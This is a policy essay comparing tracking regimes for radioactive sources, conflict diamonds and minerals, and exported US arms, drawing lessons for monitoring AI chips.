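The accident that best shows why disused sources need tracking happened in Goiânia, Brazil. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), Brazil's nuclear commission, CNEN, let a private clinic import a caesium-137 source in 1971 to treat cancer. A physicist and one of the clinic's doctors were jointly responsible for the source and had to tell CNEN of any significant change.

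Around the end of 1985 the clinic moved. It took another radiotherapy machine with it but left behind the one containing caesium, amid a dispute over who owned the contents of the old building. CNEN, which had the license on file, did not receive the notice that the license required. It was also unlikely to find out for itself, because it was not responsible for inspecting clinics. A 1975 law had given that task to the federal health ministry, which passed it on to the states, and some states inspected more thoroughly than others.

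In September 1987 two men who had heard that the derelict clinic contained something valuable removed the part of the machine that held the source and took it away in a wheelbarrow. One of them punctured the capsule with a screwdriver. A scrap dealer bought the pieces, saw that the powder inside glowed blue, and gave some to his family. People rubbed it on their skin like carnival glitter. Doctors mistook the first victims' symptoms for a food allergy. After two weeks the dealer's wife, who suspected the powder, took what was left of the source to the public health office by bus.

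She and three others, including a six-year-old girl, died. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found 249 with contamination on or in their bodies. To clean up 93 grams of caesium chloride, crews demolished seven houses and produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste. The IAEA attributes part of that volume to political pressure, which led officials to set stricter cleanup limits than necessary.

The source had an activity of 50.9 TBq, so it would be Category 2 under today's American system. The clinic would have had to confirm in January 1986 and again in January 1987 that it still had the source. Each missed confirmation would have given officials a chance to ask questions, but only if somebody followed up. Caesium-137 loses half its activity every 30 years, so the source would have stayed above the tracking threshold for another 170 years, longer than most clinics stay open.

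### How sources become orphans

Regulators call a source an orphan when it is outside their control, usually because someone has lost, abandoned or stolen it. Owners often have a financial reason to neglect a source they no longer use. A broker told GAO that disposing of a Category 2 caesium source may cost $200,000 to $220,000. Storing it looks much cheaper, and the NRC does not require disposal until the owner ends all licensed work at the site.

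Some owners cannot dispose of a source even if they want to. Oil companies lower capsules of americium-241 into wells, and since 2003 all new americium has come from abroad. The United States has no permanent disposal site that accepts these foreign sources. As of 2023 the country had up to 1,000 of them, and hundreds were probably past their working life of about 15 years. Oil firms often fail when oil prices fall. A recycling company told GAO of a few cases in which it could not take a source from a closing firm, and nobody knew what would happen to the source.

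These americium sources show several ways a tracking regime can fail. The serial number wears off the casing. Companies sell the sources secondhand, so a new owner may not know where one came from. Because the sources are in Category 3, there is often no central record to check. After the NRC tightened security for Category 2, several oil-service companies considered redesigning their tools to use sources just below the Category 2 threshold, much as drug makers switch to unlisted chemicals.

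The NRC warned in 2014 that sources are more likely to be abandoned the longer they sit unused. It also sees little danger in long storage, because the same security rules apply whether or not a source is in use, but the warning is more convincing. Records tend to go out of date when an item loses its value to the person who has to maintain them. A hospital that treats patients with a source every day will notice at once if it disappears, but after the hospital stops using it, the staff who knew about it leave and the source becomes an expense.

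Many orphan sources end up in scrap metal. In August 2025 the FDA warned Americans about frozen shrimp from an Indonesian exporter after port inspectors detected caesium-137 in its shipping containers. Indonesian authorities traced the contamination to a plant near Jakarta that melted scrap metal. The amount in the shrimp was far below the FDA's safety limit, but the plant had contaminated other businesses in its industrial area. Melting a source destroys its serial number, so investigators cannot use the number to find its last owner.

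Sources in daily use can also be lost. In January 2023 a capsule smaller than a coin fell off a truck in Western Australia on a 1,400-kilometre journey from a Rio Tinto mine to Perth. Nobody noticed for about two weeks, but searchers with radiation detectors then found it beside the road within days. The American tracking system would not have covered the capsule, because its activity of 0.019 TBq was too low.

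### How many go missing

Governments reported 147 incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material to an IAEA database for 2024, according to IAEA (2025). Three probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 123 did not, and the IAEA had too little information to classify the other 21. The share involving trafficking or malicious use was therefore between 2 and 16 percent.

Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730, or 16 percent, of the 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. More than half of the thefts happened during authorized transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), and in the past decade the share was nearly 70 percent. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in more than 59 percent of the transport cases, nobody has recovered the material.

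Most thieves may not have wanted anything radioactive, and some were probably after the truck or the metal. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), only 359 of the incidents were probably connected to trafficking or malicious use, so at least half of the thefts were not among them. The database can't provide an evasion rate, because governments report voluntarily and can't report a source that nobody has noticed is missing.

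### Undercover purchases

GAO has repeatedly tested whether a criminal could buy radioactive material by posing as a legitimate company. In a test published in 2016, it invented three companies and applied for licenses. Officials stopped two. The third obtained a genuine license for a Category 3 source and ordered one. Investigators then altered a copy of the license and ordered another from a second seller, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The two orders added up to about 1.2 TBq of americium, twice the Category 2 threshold. GAO did not complete the purchases, but both sellers were ready to deliver. Each seller saw an order within the limit and nobody added the orders together, as with cold medicine before states linked their logbooks.

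Starting in 2020, GAO tried again to buy radioactive material, using five shell companies and forged licenses. This time the sellers shipped it (*Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, GAO, 2022). Sellers of Category 1 and 2 sources have to verify a buyer's license with regulators, but sellers of Category 3 sources could rely on a paper copy. GAO urged the NRC to require verification for Category 3 immediately and to make licenses harder to forge. The NRC chose to write a new rule instead. In 2023, it did not expect to finish the rule until June 2025. GAO said the planned rule would only partly meet its recommendations.

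In April 2026 the NRC proposed lighter physical security rules for the more dangerous sources, Categories 1 and 2. Holders would no longer have to check every week that their Category 2 material is still there, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Beefs Up Rules to Shield Radioactive Materials Better*. They would also repeat security training every three years instead of every year, which would save about 960 holders $71 million over a decade. That is roughly $7,400 per holder per year, ten times what the average holder spends on reports to the tracking system, so keeping the registry up to date costs little compared with guarding the sources.

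### Paying for the end of a source's life

The simplest remedy is for the government to collect unwanted sources. The Office of Radiological Security, part of the US Department of Energy, had recovered 48,448 sources by March 2025. It also works abroad, and in 2026 it helped remove a cobalt source from an old cancer-treatment machine in Guatemala (ExchangeMonitor, *U.S. removes cobalt-60 source from Guatemala in radiological security effort*, 2026). The department expected to spend almost $59 million in fiscal 2022 removing and replacing machines, most of which contained caesium. Free collection reduces the danger, but it gives owners a reason to wait for the government to pay.

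Manufacturers can take sources back, and this works best for materials that decay quickly. Iridium-192 loses half its activity in 74 days, so users regularly exchange old sources for new ones. Caesium lasts for decades, and by the time a hospital wants to return a source, the maker may have closed. Returning a source across borders is harder still, because some countries' laws do not allow for it, according to the NRC's *Implementation Plan for the Radiation Source Protection and Security Task Force Report* (2025).

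A deposit makes the buyer pay for disposal in advance. Suppose disposal costs $200,000 and the expected fine for abandoning a source, allowing for the chance of not getting caught, is $50,000. A refundable deposit would have to exceed $150,000 to make disposal cheaper than abandonment. An owner who is about to go bankrupt may not fear the fine, so the deposit would have to cover the full $200,000.

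Illinois already requires buyers to guarantee disposal costs for most sources in Category 3 and above. The NRC requires a similar guarantee for caesium only above 3,700 TBq, more than 70 times the activity of the Goiânia source. It plans to lower the threshold, but in 2023 it did not expect a final rule until December 2027. Texas, Florida and Oregon instead tell owners to dispose of any source they have not used for two years or explain why they need it. Oregon also charges owners a yearly fee for each source they keep. A deposit on AI chips could give data centers a similar reason to report what happened to old ones, but smugglers would add the deposit to their prices.

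Radiation alarms at scrapyards, steel mills and ports can detect sources missing from the records. In 1983 workers in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, sold an old cancer-treatment machine for scrap, and foundries turned the metal into contaminated steel. The authorities learned of it in January 1984, when a truck carrying some of the steel set off an alarm at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A detector at the scrapyard gate might have caught the source before it reached the foundries, although a capsule still inside its lead shielding can pass undetected. AI chips give off no radiation, so officials could not find lost ones this way.

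## Certifying the origin of diamonds and minerals

Unlike radioactive capsules, rough diamonds and metal ores have no serial numbers, and dealers and smelters mix them several times before they reach a shop. Governments that want to stop armed groups from selling them therefore rely on documents that travel with each parcel or bag. But a genuine document can accompany goods that came from somewhere other than the origin it certifies. Neither the diamond scheme nor the rules on four metals from central Africa have clearly reduced the violence linked to the trade.

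### Sealed parcels and government certificates

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly with diamonds. Governments, diamond companies and campaign groups began meeting in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000, and the certification scheme they designed, the Kimberley Process, started in 2003. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as one participant, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

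Under the Kimberley Process, each member government first has to control diamonds between the mine and the border. Officials then seal a parcel of rough stones in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate stating the stones' weight and value. The importing country checks the seal and certificate and confirms that the parcel arrived. Members may not trade rough diamonds with non-members, so a country that loses its membership loses almost the whole legal market. Members also publish production and trade figures, which others can compare.

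The certificate applies to a parcel as a whole rather than to each stone in it. A dealer in Dubai or Antwerp sorts the stones by size and quality and combines them with stones from elsewhere. If the dealer exports the new parcel, the local government certifies it as mixed origin. The scheme does not cover polished stones. For those, buyers depend on a system of warranties, which Israeli Diamond Industry's *The Kimberley Process* describes as self-regulation.

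Companies can scan a large rough diamond and recognize it later, but most stones are too cheap to justify scanning. India imported about 106 million carats in 2025 for around $11 billion, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). That is about $104 per carat, and many stones weigh a small fraction of a carat.

### Whether certificates cut the trade in conflict diamonds

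In 2013 South Africa's mining minister said that 99 percent of the diamonds traded worldwide were conflict-free (SAnews, *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade*, 2013). Nobody can count conflict diamonds directly, because they look like any others. Countries in the Kimberley Process mine more than 99 percent of the world's rough diamonds, so such figures may partly measure how much of the supply comes from member countries.

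The share of conflict diamonds before the scheme is also uncertain. De Beers, then the dominant diamond company, had a commercial reason to prefer a low number and put the share at 3.7 percent of world production by value in 1999. Supporters of the scheme, who have a reason to prefer a high number, often cite an estimate of up to 15 percent. A drop to 1 percent would be a fall of about 3 points from the De Beers figure, or up to 14 from the higher estimate.

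Most of the fall in the conflict-diamond share probably came before the Kimberley scheme began in 2003. De Beers estimated that there were about $255 million of conflict diamonds in 1999, of which roughly $220 million came from Angola and Sierra Leone. The wars in both countries ended in 2002. Removing them from the 1999 estimate cuts the share from 3.7 percent to about 0.5 percent.

Defenders can answer that earlier certificates helped end the wars. The UN banned uncertified diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone in 2000. Sierra Leone's legal exports grew from about $1 million in 1999 to more than $140 million in 2005. Certificates deserve only part of the credit for this growth, because peace also let miners and dealers return, but they gave the government a way to bring the trade back into legal channels.

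The 99 percent claim also depends on a narrow definition of conflict diamonds, which covers only rough diamonds that rebels or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government. The definition excludes diamonds that finance a government's own violence.

### Marange, the Central African Republic and the trade figures

In late 2008 soldiers killed more than 200 people while taking over the Marange diamond fields in Zimbabwe, according to Human Rights Watch. The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds failed to cover Marange's stones because the soldiers worked for the government. Members still halted exports from Marange in 2009 over smuggling and other breaches of the scheme's rules, but dealers kept the trade going by carrying stones across the border into Mozambique, which was not then a member.

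The members let Marange export again in November 2011. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to expose conflict diamonds, left the scheme a month later. It cited Marange, continued smuggling from Côte d'Ivoire, and the lack of serious action against Venezuela despite years of rule-breaking. In 2012 Zimbabwe produced about 12 million of the world's 128 million carats, mostly at Marange. Counting those stones as tainted would have put the tainted share near 9 percent by volume, although the worst killings had taken place four years earlier.

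The Central African Republic did fit the definition. Rebels seized the capital in March 2013, and the Kimberley Process suspended the country that May. UN investigators estimated that smugglers took out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, over roughly the next year and a half. Some stones went to Cameroon, a member that mines its own diamonds. If a dealer there passes off a smuggled stone as local, the stone can be exported with a genuine certificate. Members let parts of the Central African Republic resume exports in 2016 and lifted the last restrictions in 2024.

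Trade statistics can expose this kind of laundering when it is large enough. In 2004 the scheme expelled the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbor of the Democratic Republic of Congo, because it was exporting far more diamonds than it could have mined or lawfully imported. But when the amount smuggled is modest and the neighbor records the stones as its own production, its production and exports rise together and the figures still match. Stones that never receive a certificate do not appear in any country's figures. Comparing Malaysian and Chinese records of server trade has the same limits.

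### Attempts to widen the definition

Members have argued for years about whether the definition of conflict diamonds should include violence by governments. In May 2025 an association of African producers proposed new wording, which the World Diamond Council, the industry's main body, said had broad support. The November 2025 meeting in Dubai ended without agreement, and campaign groups said vetoes came from all sides. The December 2026 meeting in New Delhi also failed to reach agreement, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. That meeting did adopt four administrative decisions, including a budget for the secretariat. Ghana will chair next, and the council plans to ask it to restart the talks.

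Decisions need consensus, so a government can block a rule aimed at itself. Russia is a member and mines about a third of the world's diamonds by volume. In New Delhi, the participants could not even agree to acknowledge concerns that diamonds help finance Russia's war against Ukraine.

The G7 group of rich democracies therefore acted outside the scheme. Its members banned diamonds directly from Russia in January 2024 and began banning Russian stones polished in other countries that March. They also planned to register rough diamonds, mainly in Antwerp, and trace each from there to the shop. The plan concentrated on stones of at least half a carat, which avoids the cost of tracking the smallest ones. African producers objected that routing their stones through Antwerp would add delay and expense for countries that had done nothing wrong. The EU postponed compulsory tracing from September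 2024 to March 2025 and then to January 2026. American customs relied on importers' declarations, which are much cheaper than tracing but much easier to falsify.

### What the law asks of companies that use minerals

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo tax or control mines that produce tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, all of which electronics makers use. Tantalum, from an ore called coltan, goes into the capacitors that store energy in phones and computers.

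In 2010 Congress required companies listed in the United States to disclose whether their products contain these metals from Congo or its neighbors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, wrote the detailed rule in 2012. A company first decides whether a product needs one of the metals and, if so, makes a reasonable inquiry into the metal's country of origin. If the metal may have come from Congo or a neighbor, the company has to carry out due diligence, which means investigating the chain of custody, and report what it finds. Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases supported conflict only has to report the fact and faces no sanction.

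Even that duty has weakened. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government could not force companies to declare that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", because this violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff have said since 2017 that they will not recommend action against companies that leave out the due-diligence part. In 2023 only seven of 1,017 filers submitted an independent audit.

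The EU's law, in force since January 2021, applies earlier in the supply chain, to companies that import the ores and metals above set volumes rather than companies that sell finished phones. Importers must check their suppliers and have outside auditors review those checks. The law covers conflict areas anywhere in the world, which gives buyers less reason to avoid any one region.

### Tags at the mine and audits at the smelter

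The usual method at the mine is "bag and tag". Officials approve a site as free of armed groups, and an agent there seals the ore in a bag with a numbered tag. The tag number goes into the records of each trader and exporter who handles the bag on its way to a smelter. The largest such scheme is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which the tin and tantalum industries set up.

The tag on a bag of ore cannot prove where the ore came from. Someone can make ore from a militia's mine look legitimate by taking it to an approved mine or obtaining spare tags. In 2022 Global Witness reported that ITSCI had let this happen in two Congolese provinces, including with ore from mines that armed groups occupied. Officials also inspected only about two-thirds of Congo's small mines between 2017 and 2021, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

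Smelting permanently mixes ore from different mines. If a smelter melts 90 tonnes of ore from approved mines with 10 tonnes from a rebel mine, every kilogram of metal it sells contains some from both sources, and no later test can separate them. Controls therefore have to work before the ore is smelted.

Smelters are also the choke point, because few of them process these ores, while a single manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers. The main audit program, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, has outside auditors check how a smelter buys its ore and lists the smelters that pass. In 2023, 79 percent of filing companies used data from such programs. AI chips have an even tighter choke point in the few foundries that make them. But ore is smuggled before it reaches the smelter, so an audit there has some chance of catching it, while chips are smuggled after they leave the foundry.

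Some smelters have left the audit programs, arguing that many of their direct customers do not have to report to the SEC. Those that stay often treat their sources as a trade secret, so some programs publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. A phone maker can then learn that its smelter passed the audit, but not where the metal came from.

### What compliance cost

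Forecasts of the cost of the SEC's conflict minerals rule differed more than a hundredfold. Most of the figures appear in *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*, a post on the corporate-law blog The Race to the Bottom, and GAO recorded the SEC's final estimate.

| Source | Initial cost |
|---|---|
| SEC, when it proposed the rule | $71.2 million |
| Tulane University, before the final rule | $7.93 billion |
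| SEC, with the final rule | $3 billion to $4 billion |
| Tulane University, survey after the first filings | $709.7 million |

The blog concluded that the SEC had come quite close, but it used the $71.2 million figure, which was a tenth of the surveyed cost. The SEC's final estimate was four to six times too high, largely because the SEC expected about 6,000 companies to file and only 1,321 did. Scaling the final estimate to 1,321 companies gives $660 million to $880 million, a range that includes the survey's result.

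The survey also has weaknesses, since it rests on 112 replies and leaves out suppliers that had to answer questionnaires but did not file. The average filer spent $545,962, and companies with revenue under $100 million spent $190,333, according to MSCI's *SEC’s Conflict Minerals Rule Cost $709.7 Million* (2014). Staff time made up 59 percent of the total. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) calls part of the SEC's reasoning "pure guesswork". The SEC forecast continuing costs of $207 million to $609 million a year.

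### Companies that cannot name the origin

GAO examined a sample of company filings for each audit. The table shows how many of the companies that carried out due diligence still could not determine where their minerals came from.

| Year of filing | Unable to determine origin |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% |
| 2020 | 44% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 62% |

The first figure comes from GAO (2016), the second from GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021), and the third from its *Conflict Minerals* audit of the 2022 filings. The 2023 sample had a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. If the other samples had similar margins, the rise from 2022 to 2023 could be chance, but the 18-point rise since 2020 probably is not. After nine years of practice, companies were doing little better than in 2015.

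Filers had trouble mainly with their suppliers. About two-thirds complained of complex supply chains or of getting no information on individual products. A supplier may list every smelter used for anything it sells, including goods the customer never bought. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42 percent did not get answers from all of them.

Only 15 percent of the companies that did due diligence in 2023 could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not. Yet investigators who visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 found armed groups, soldiers or criminals interfering at 35 percent of the small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and at 55 percent of the gold mines. The companies that could answer may have cleaner suppliers, but a company that suspects its minerals financed armed groups also has good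 reason to report that it could not tell.

### Effects on violence and on miners

GAO tested whether the American law made eastern Congo safer. It used monthly records of battles and attacks from 2004 to 2022 to compare how violence changed after July 2010 in districts where the law should have mattered most and in districts where it should have mattered less. It controlled for lasting differences between districts, events that affected the whole region, mineral prices and rainfall.

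After the law, violence increased in affected districts with small gold mines. In the average such district, the chance of any violence in a given month rose by 43 to 95 percent, so a 20 percent chance would have become 29 to 39 percent. Armed groups that lost income from tin and tantalum seem to have moved to gold, which is valuable and easy to carry and melt. Much of it goes to jewelers in the Middle East and Asia who do not file with the SEC.

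Other studies mostly agree. Parker and Vadheim (2017) found more looting and more attacks on civilians in the first years after the law. Bloem (2023) estimated that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016.

These designs can't fully separate the effects of the American law from those of a Congolese mining ban. In September 2010 Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for six months, and GAO, following earlier research, used that ban to help decide which districts the law affected most. Baik and colleagues (2024) looked instead at what happened after companies began filing in 2014, and found that conflict became less likely in districts with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. That suggests that disclosure did some good where ore was traceable, and that part of the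 early harm came from the ban and from buyers leaving. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that it says did not materially change the results.

There is less evidence on miners' incomes. Bloem found that the law reduced the number of workers by 42 to 51 percent at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers visited between 2009 and 2017. He suggests that losing work gave some miners more reason to join militias. A 2020 study matched mining communities that had a tagging scheme with similar ones that did not. Households in the communities with tagging reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and saw more government mining agents, but did not report feeling safer.

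Defenders say a disclosure rule could never have ended the war. Experts told GAO that minerals sustain the fighting but did not start it, and that armed groups also make money from roadblocks, crops, timber and kidnapping. Industry representatives credit the rule with making companies look into their supply chains at all. This is a fair defense of disclosure, but it gives up on the purpose Congress gave the law.

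The rule remained in force in 2026, and companies had to file by June 1, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). On June 2, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee urged President Trump in a letter to end, revise or waive the rule (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). They argued that it drove American firms out of central Africa and left the region to China. They quoted a Rwandan official who called the result an "Africa-free" minerals market, not a conflict-free one.

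### Coltan from Rubaya

The mines at Rubaya in eastern Congo produce about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. M23, an armed group that Rwanda's military supports, captured them in April 2024. UN experts estimate that M23 earns at least $800,000 a month from taxing about 120 tonnes of coltan, according to Swissinfo. Traders pay M23 $4 a kilogram and the Rwandan government another $3, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). At $4 a kilogram, M23 would collect only $480,000 on 120 tonnes, so the UN figure must include other charges.

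Much of the ore goes to Rwanda, which also mines coltan. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) reports that UN experts found at least 150 tonnes had mixed with Rwandan production in 2024, the worst contamination of the region's supply chain on record. The true amount is probably much larger. Global Witness estimates that smugglers brought at least 1,400 tonnes into Rwanda within a year of the takeover, according to bne IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda*. Global Witness' own report, *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026), puts the total at more than 2,000 tonnes.

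Rwanda says that its mining sector is regulated and formal, but the UN experts said in July 2025 that Rwandan authorities had inflated domestic production figures to disguise smuggled ore, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*. The experts' latest report, published in June 2026, found that mineral fraud into Rwanda had increased in 2025.

Global Witness accuses ITSCI of laundering the ore with its tags. ITSCI responds that its tagged exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from Rwanda fell by 11 percent in 2025 to 6,646 tonnes, while Rwanda's official exports rose by 33 percent to 13,295 tonnes. The trade outside ITSCI therefore grew from about 2,500 tonnes to 6,600 in one year. ITSCI has also suspended six exporters and stopped giving tags to companies that used several tagging schemes at once without proper controls.

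The reply is strong for tin, which accounts for most of that growth, but weaker for coltan (tantalum ore). ITSCI's percentages imply that it tagged roughly 2,400 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in 2024 and 2,100 in 2025. Other countries recorded importing about 3,000 and 3,300 tonnes from Rwanda in those years. So at most about 1,200 tonnes a year left Rwanda without ITSCI tags, less than the 1,400 tonnes that Global Witness says was smuggled in. If both sets of figures are right, some of the smuggled coltan carried ITSCI tags, unless traders stored it or exported it unrecorded.

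Manufacturers can't easily buy elsewhere, because Congo and Rwanda produced around 60 percent of the world's tantalum in 2024. Global Witness warns that demand from AI data centers could make matters worse, in a press release carried by allAfrica (2026). In its filing for 2025, quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple said it found "no reasonable basis for concluding" that any of its smelters had financed armed groups. Samsung told Global Witness that it had no concerns about a Chinese smelter named in the investigation and pointed to the smelter's audit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nvidia did not reply. An audit can establish that a smelter collected the right documents for every bag, but those documents would also be in order if someone in Rwanda had put a valid tag on Congolese ore.

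## Checking on buyers of exported American arms

Mineral audits rely mainly on documents, but American officials also visit the buyers of exported weapons, and once a year they try to read the serial number on every item of the most sensitive types. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program monitors arms that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The State Department's Blue Lantern program monitors arms that American companies sell abroad under license, as the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* explains. Blue Lantern dates from 1990, according to FAS, a research group that obtained some of the program's records. Congress required monitoring in 1996, and the Defense Department set up Golden Sentry in response.

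### Routine checks and yearly inventories

Governments that receive American weapons promise to use them only for agreed purposes, to keep them secure, and not to pass them on without permission. They also agree to let American officials inspect the weapons. Military cooperation offices at US embassies carry out most of the inspections.

Most equipment gets only routine monitoring. Each office has to observe at least one item, or one group of items, per country every three months. According to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025), the offices receive no money for these checks and fit them in around other work. Officials in Greece said that seeing American equipment in a military parade could count as a check. Another office had more than 480,000 routine items on its list and one funded position for all monitoring. The minimum of four checks a year would cover only a small fraction of those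 items unless each check covered a very large group.

These observations occasionally reveal possible violations. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes an official who noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested the foreign army had given them to an unauthorized unit.

Nineteen types of equipment, including certain missiles and night vision devices, get enhanced monitoring. Before delivery, an American military department normally has to certify the place where the buyer will store the weapons, except for night vision devices and some coding equipment. The serial numbers go into a database run by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency. Every year an embassy official inspects the storage site and counts all the items in the country by serial number. Missile containers carry seals, and one official told the Government Accountability Office that he examines the missile for tampering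 if a seal is broken. In fiscal 2020 the program included over 2,000 security checks covering more than 217,000 items, according to the National Law Review's *Golden Sentry Program Report FY2020*.

DSCA also sends teams to check the embassy offices. Under its manual, *End Use Monitoring*, a team rates both the office and the foreign government on a four-step scale from "Outstanding" to "Unsatisfactory". The office has 90 days to report how it has corrected any problems.

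### Blue Lantern's checks on private sales

A Blue Lantern check can take place before the State Department grants a license, between the license and shipment, or after delivery. Embassy staff carry out the checks, sometimes with officials from the department's licensing office, according to Export Law Blog's *Beware My Power, Blue Lantern's Light!* (2007). They try to establish whether the buyer exists, whether it ordered the goods and whether it can store them safely. After delivery, they can also confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared.

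The State Department chooses risky-looking cases to check. Its software compares the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 people and organizations, which it shares with BIS, the agency that controls exports of AI chips. Officials also look for unfamiliar buyers, sensitive technology and unusual shipping routes, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report FY2020*. In fiscal 2025 they reviewed 173,514 possible matches with the watch list and began checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported.

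Officials closed more than 350 cases that year and judged 27 percent unfavorable, meaning they could not verify the facts or the facts did not match the application. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In another 29 cases, officials considered the buyer unreliable or had damaging information about it. They could not confirm an order or delivery in 20 cases, or the buyer's existence in nine.

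The firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg has summarized the State Department's results from end-use checks on defense exports for several earlier years, including in *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems* and *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady*.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Unauthorized re-exports or transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
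| 2018 | 466 | 585 | 29% | 3 |
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 56% | 5 |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 30% | 4 |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% | 3 |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 36% | 4 |
| 2025 | Over 390 | Over 350 | 27% | Not given |

The share of checks with unfavorable results depends heavily on which cases officials pick. In East Asia and the Pacific it was 5 percent in 2018, 59 percent in 2019 and 17 percent in 2021. Buyers there can't have changed that much in three years. In 2019 the State Department began a series of visits to companies whose new foreign owners might divert American technology, which may explain part of that year's jump.

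An unfavorable result also rarely means officials have found diverted weapons. In the five years with figures, they found unauthorized re-exports or transfers in 19 of 1,589 closed cases, or 1.2 percent. The true share could be higher, because a company that refuses to answer may be hiding a diversion. But some of the checks took place before shipment, when nothing could have been diverted yet. Neither the 27 percent nor the 1.2 percent is an evasion rate for American arms exports as a whole.

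Blue Lantern covered about 1 percent of licenses and applications in fiscal 2020. The State Department began 187 checks in fiscal 2019 and 281 in fiscal 2021, so it was probably handling between 19,000 and 28,000 licenses and applications a year. If that number has not changed much, the 390 checks in 2025 covered 2 percent at most.

A much broader review of records, which did not start with suspicious cases, found far fewer problems. The State Department once examined nearly 35,000 shipments that exporters had sent without a license under a special exemption for Canada. In 154 of them, or 0.4 percent, the exporter's own records listed another country as the final destination, according to Jensen on JD Supra. That count covers only one type of violation and misses exporters who did not record the true destination.

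After an unfavorable check, State can refuse the license, remove a company from the license or add the company to the watch list. It can also refer the case for investigation, but did so in only seven of the 67 unfavorable cases in fiscal 2022, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. Refusing a license is the most useful of these steps because the weapons never leave the country. A visit before shipment might have exposed the pass-through company in the Supermicro case.

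### Who pays for the checks

Under the U.S. Code (2020), Congress requires a yearly report detailing the cost and staffing of monitoring. Under DSCA's rules, the price of a Golden Sentry sale includes certifying the storage site, and the buyer pays for any extra controls, such as keeping equipment in American custody. Administrative funds for arms sales and military aid cover the yearly inventories.

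Even if each of Blue Lantern's 390 checks cost €57,000, as an average nuclear inspection does, the total would be about €22 million, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of American arms sales. Those sales came to $331 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*. Officials could pay for many more checks with a small fee on each sale, but embassies would also need more staff to carry them out.

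### Serial numbers in wartime Ukraine

Yearly inventories are possible only if officials can reach the weapons. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US embassy in Kyiv closed. Thousands of sensitive weapons arrived in the country before American staff resumed even limited inventories there that October.

An inventory is overdue if nobody has counted an item within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of its last count. The Defense Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that most inventories were overdue in June 2023. A year later, the Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found a large improvement.

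| Sensitive equipment in Ukraine | June 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $1.699 billion | $2.61 billion |
| Value with overdue inventories | $1.005 billion | $200 million |
| Overdue share by value | 59% | 8% |
| Overdue share by number of items | 60% | 12% |

An overdue item is not necessarily missing. The first evaluation attributed the backlog to too few staff, restrictions on travel within Ukraine, poor control of the database and a lack of wartime procedures before December 2022. Its scope did not include whether anyone had diverted weapons.

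That month DSCA began to let governments in war zones count their own weapons. Ukrainian forces now send the American office in Kyiv an inventory every three months, and the rules allow them to use barcode scanners. The office compares each inventory with the database, and has found listed weapons that nobody had ever counted as well as weapons in Ukraine that were missing from the list.

Some of the errors came from the American side. In June 2023 the database's staff often first learned of a weapon when someone counted it in Poland or Ukraine, because the US military had not sent them the serial number. Military departments have since agreed to send the numbers before shipment. A chip registry could avoid this problem by recording each chip at the factory.

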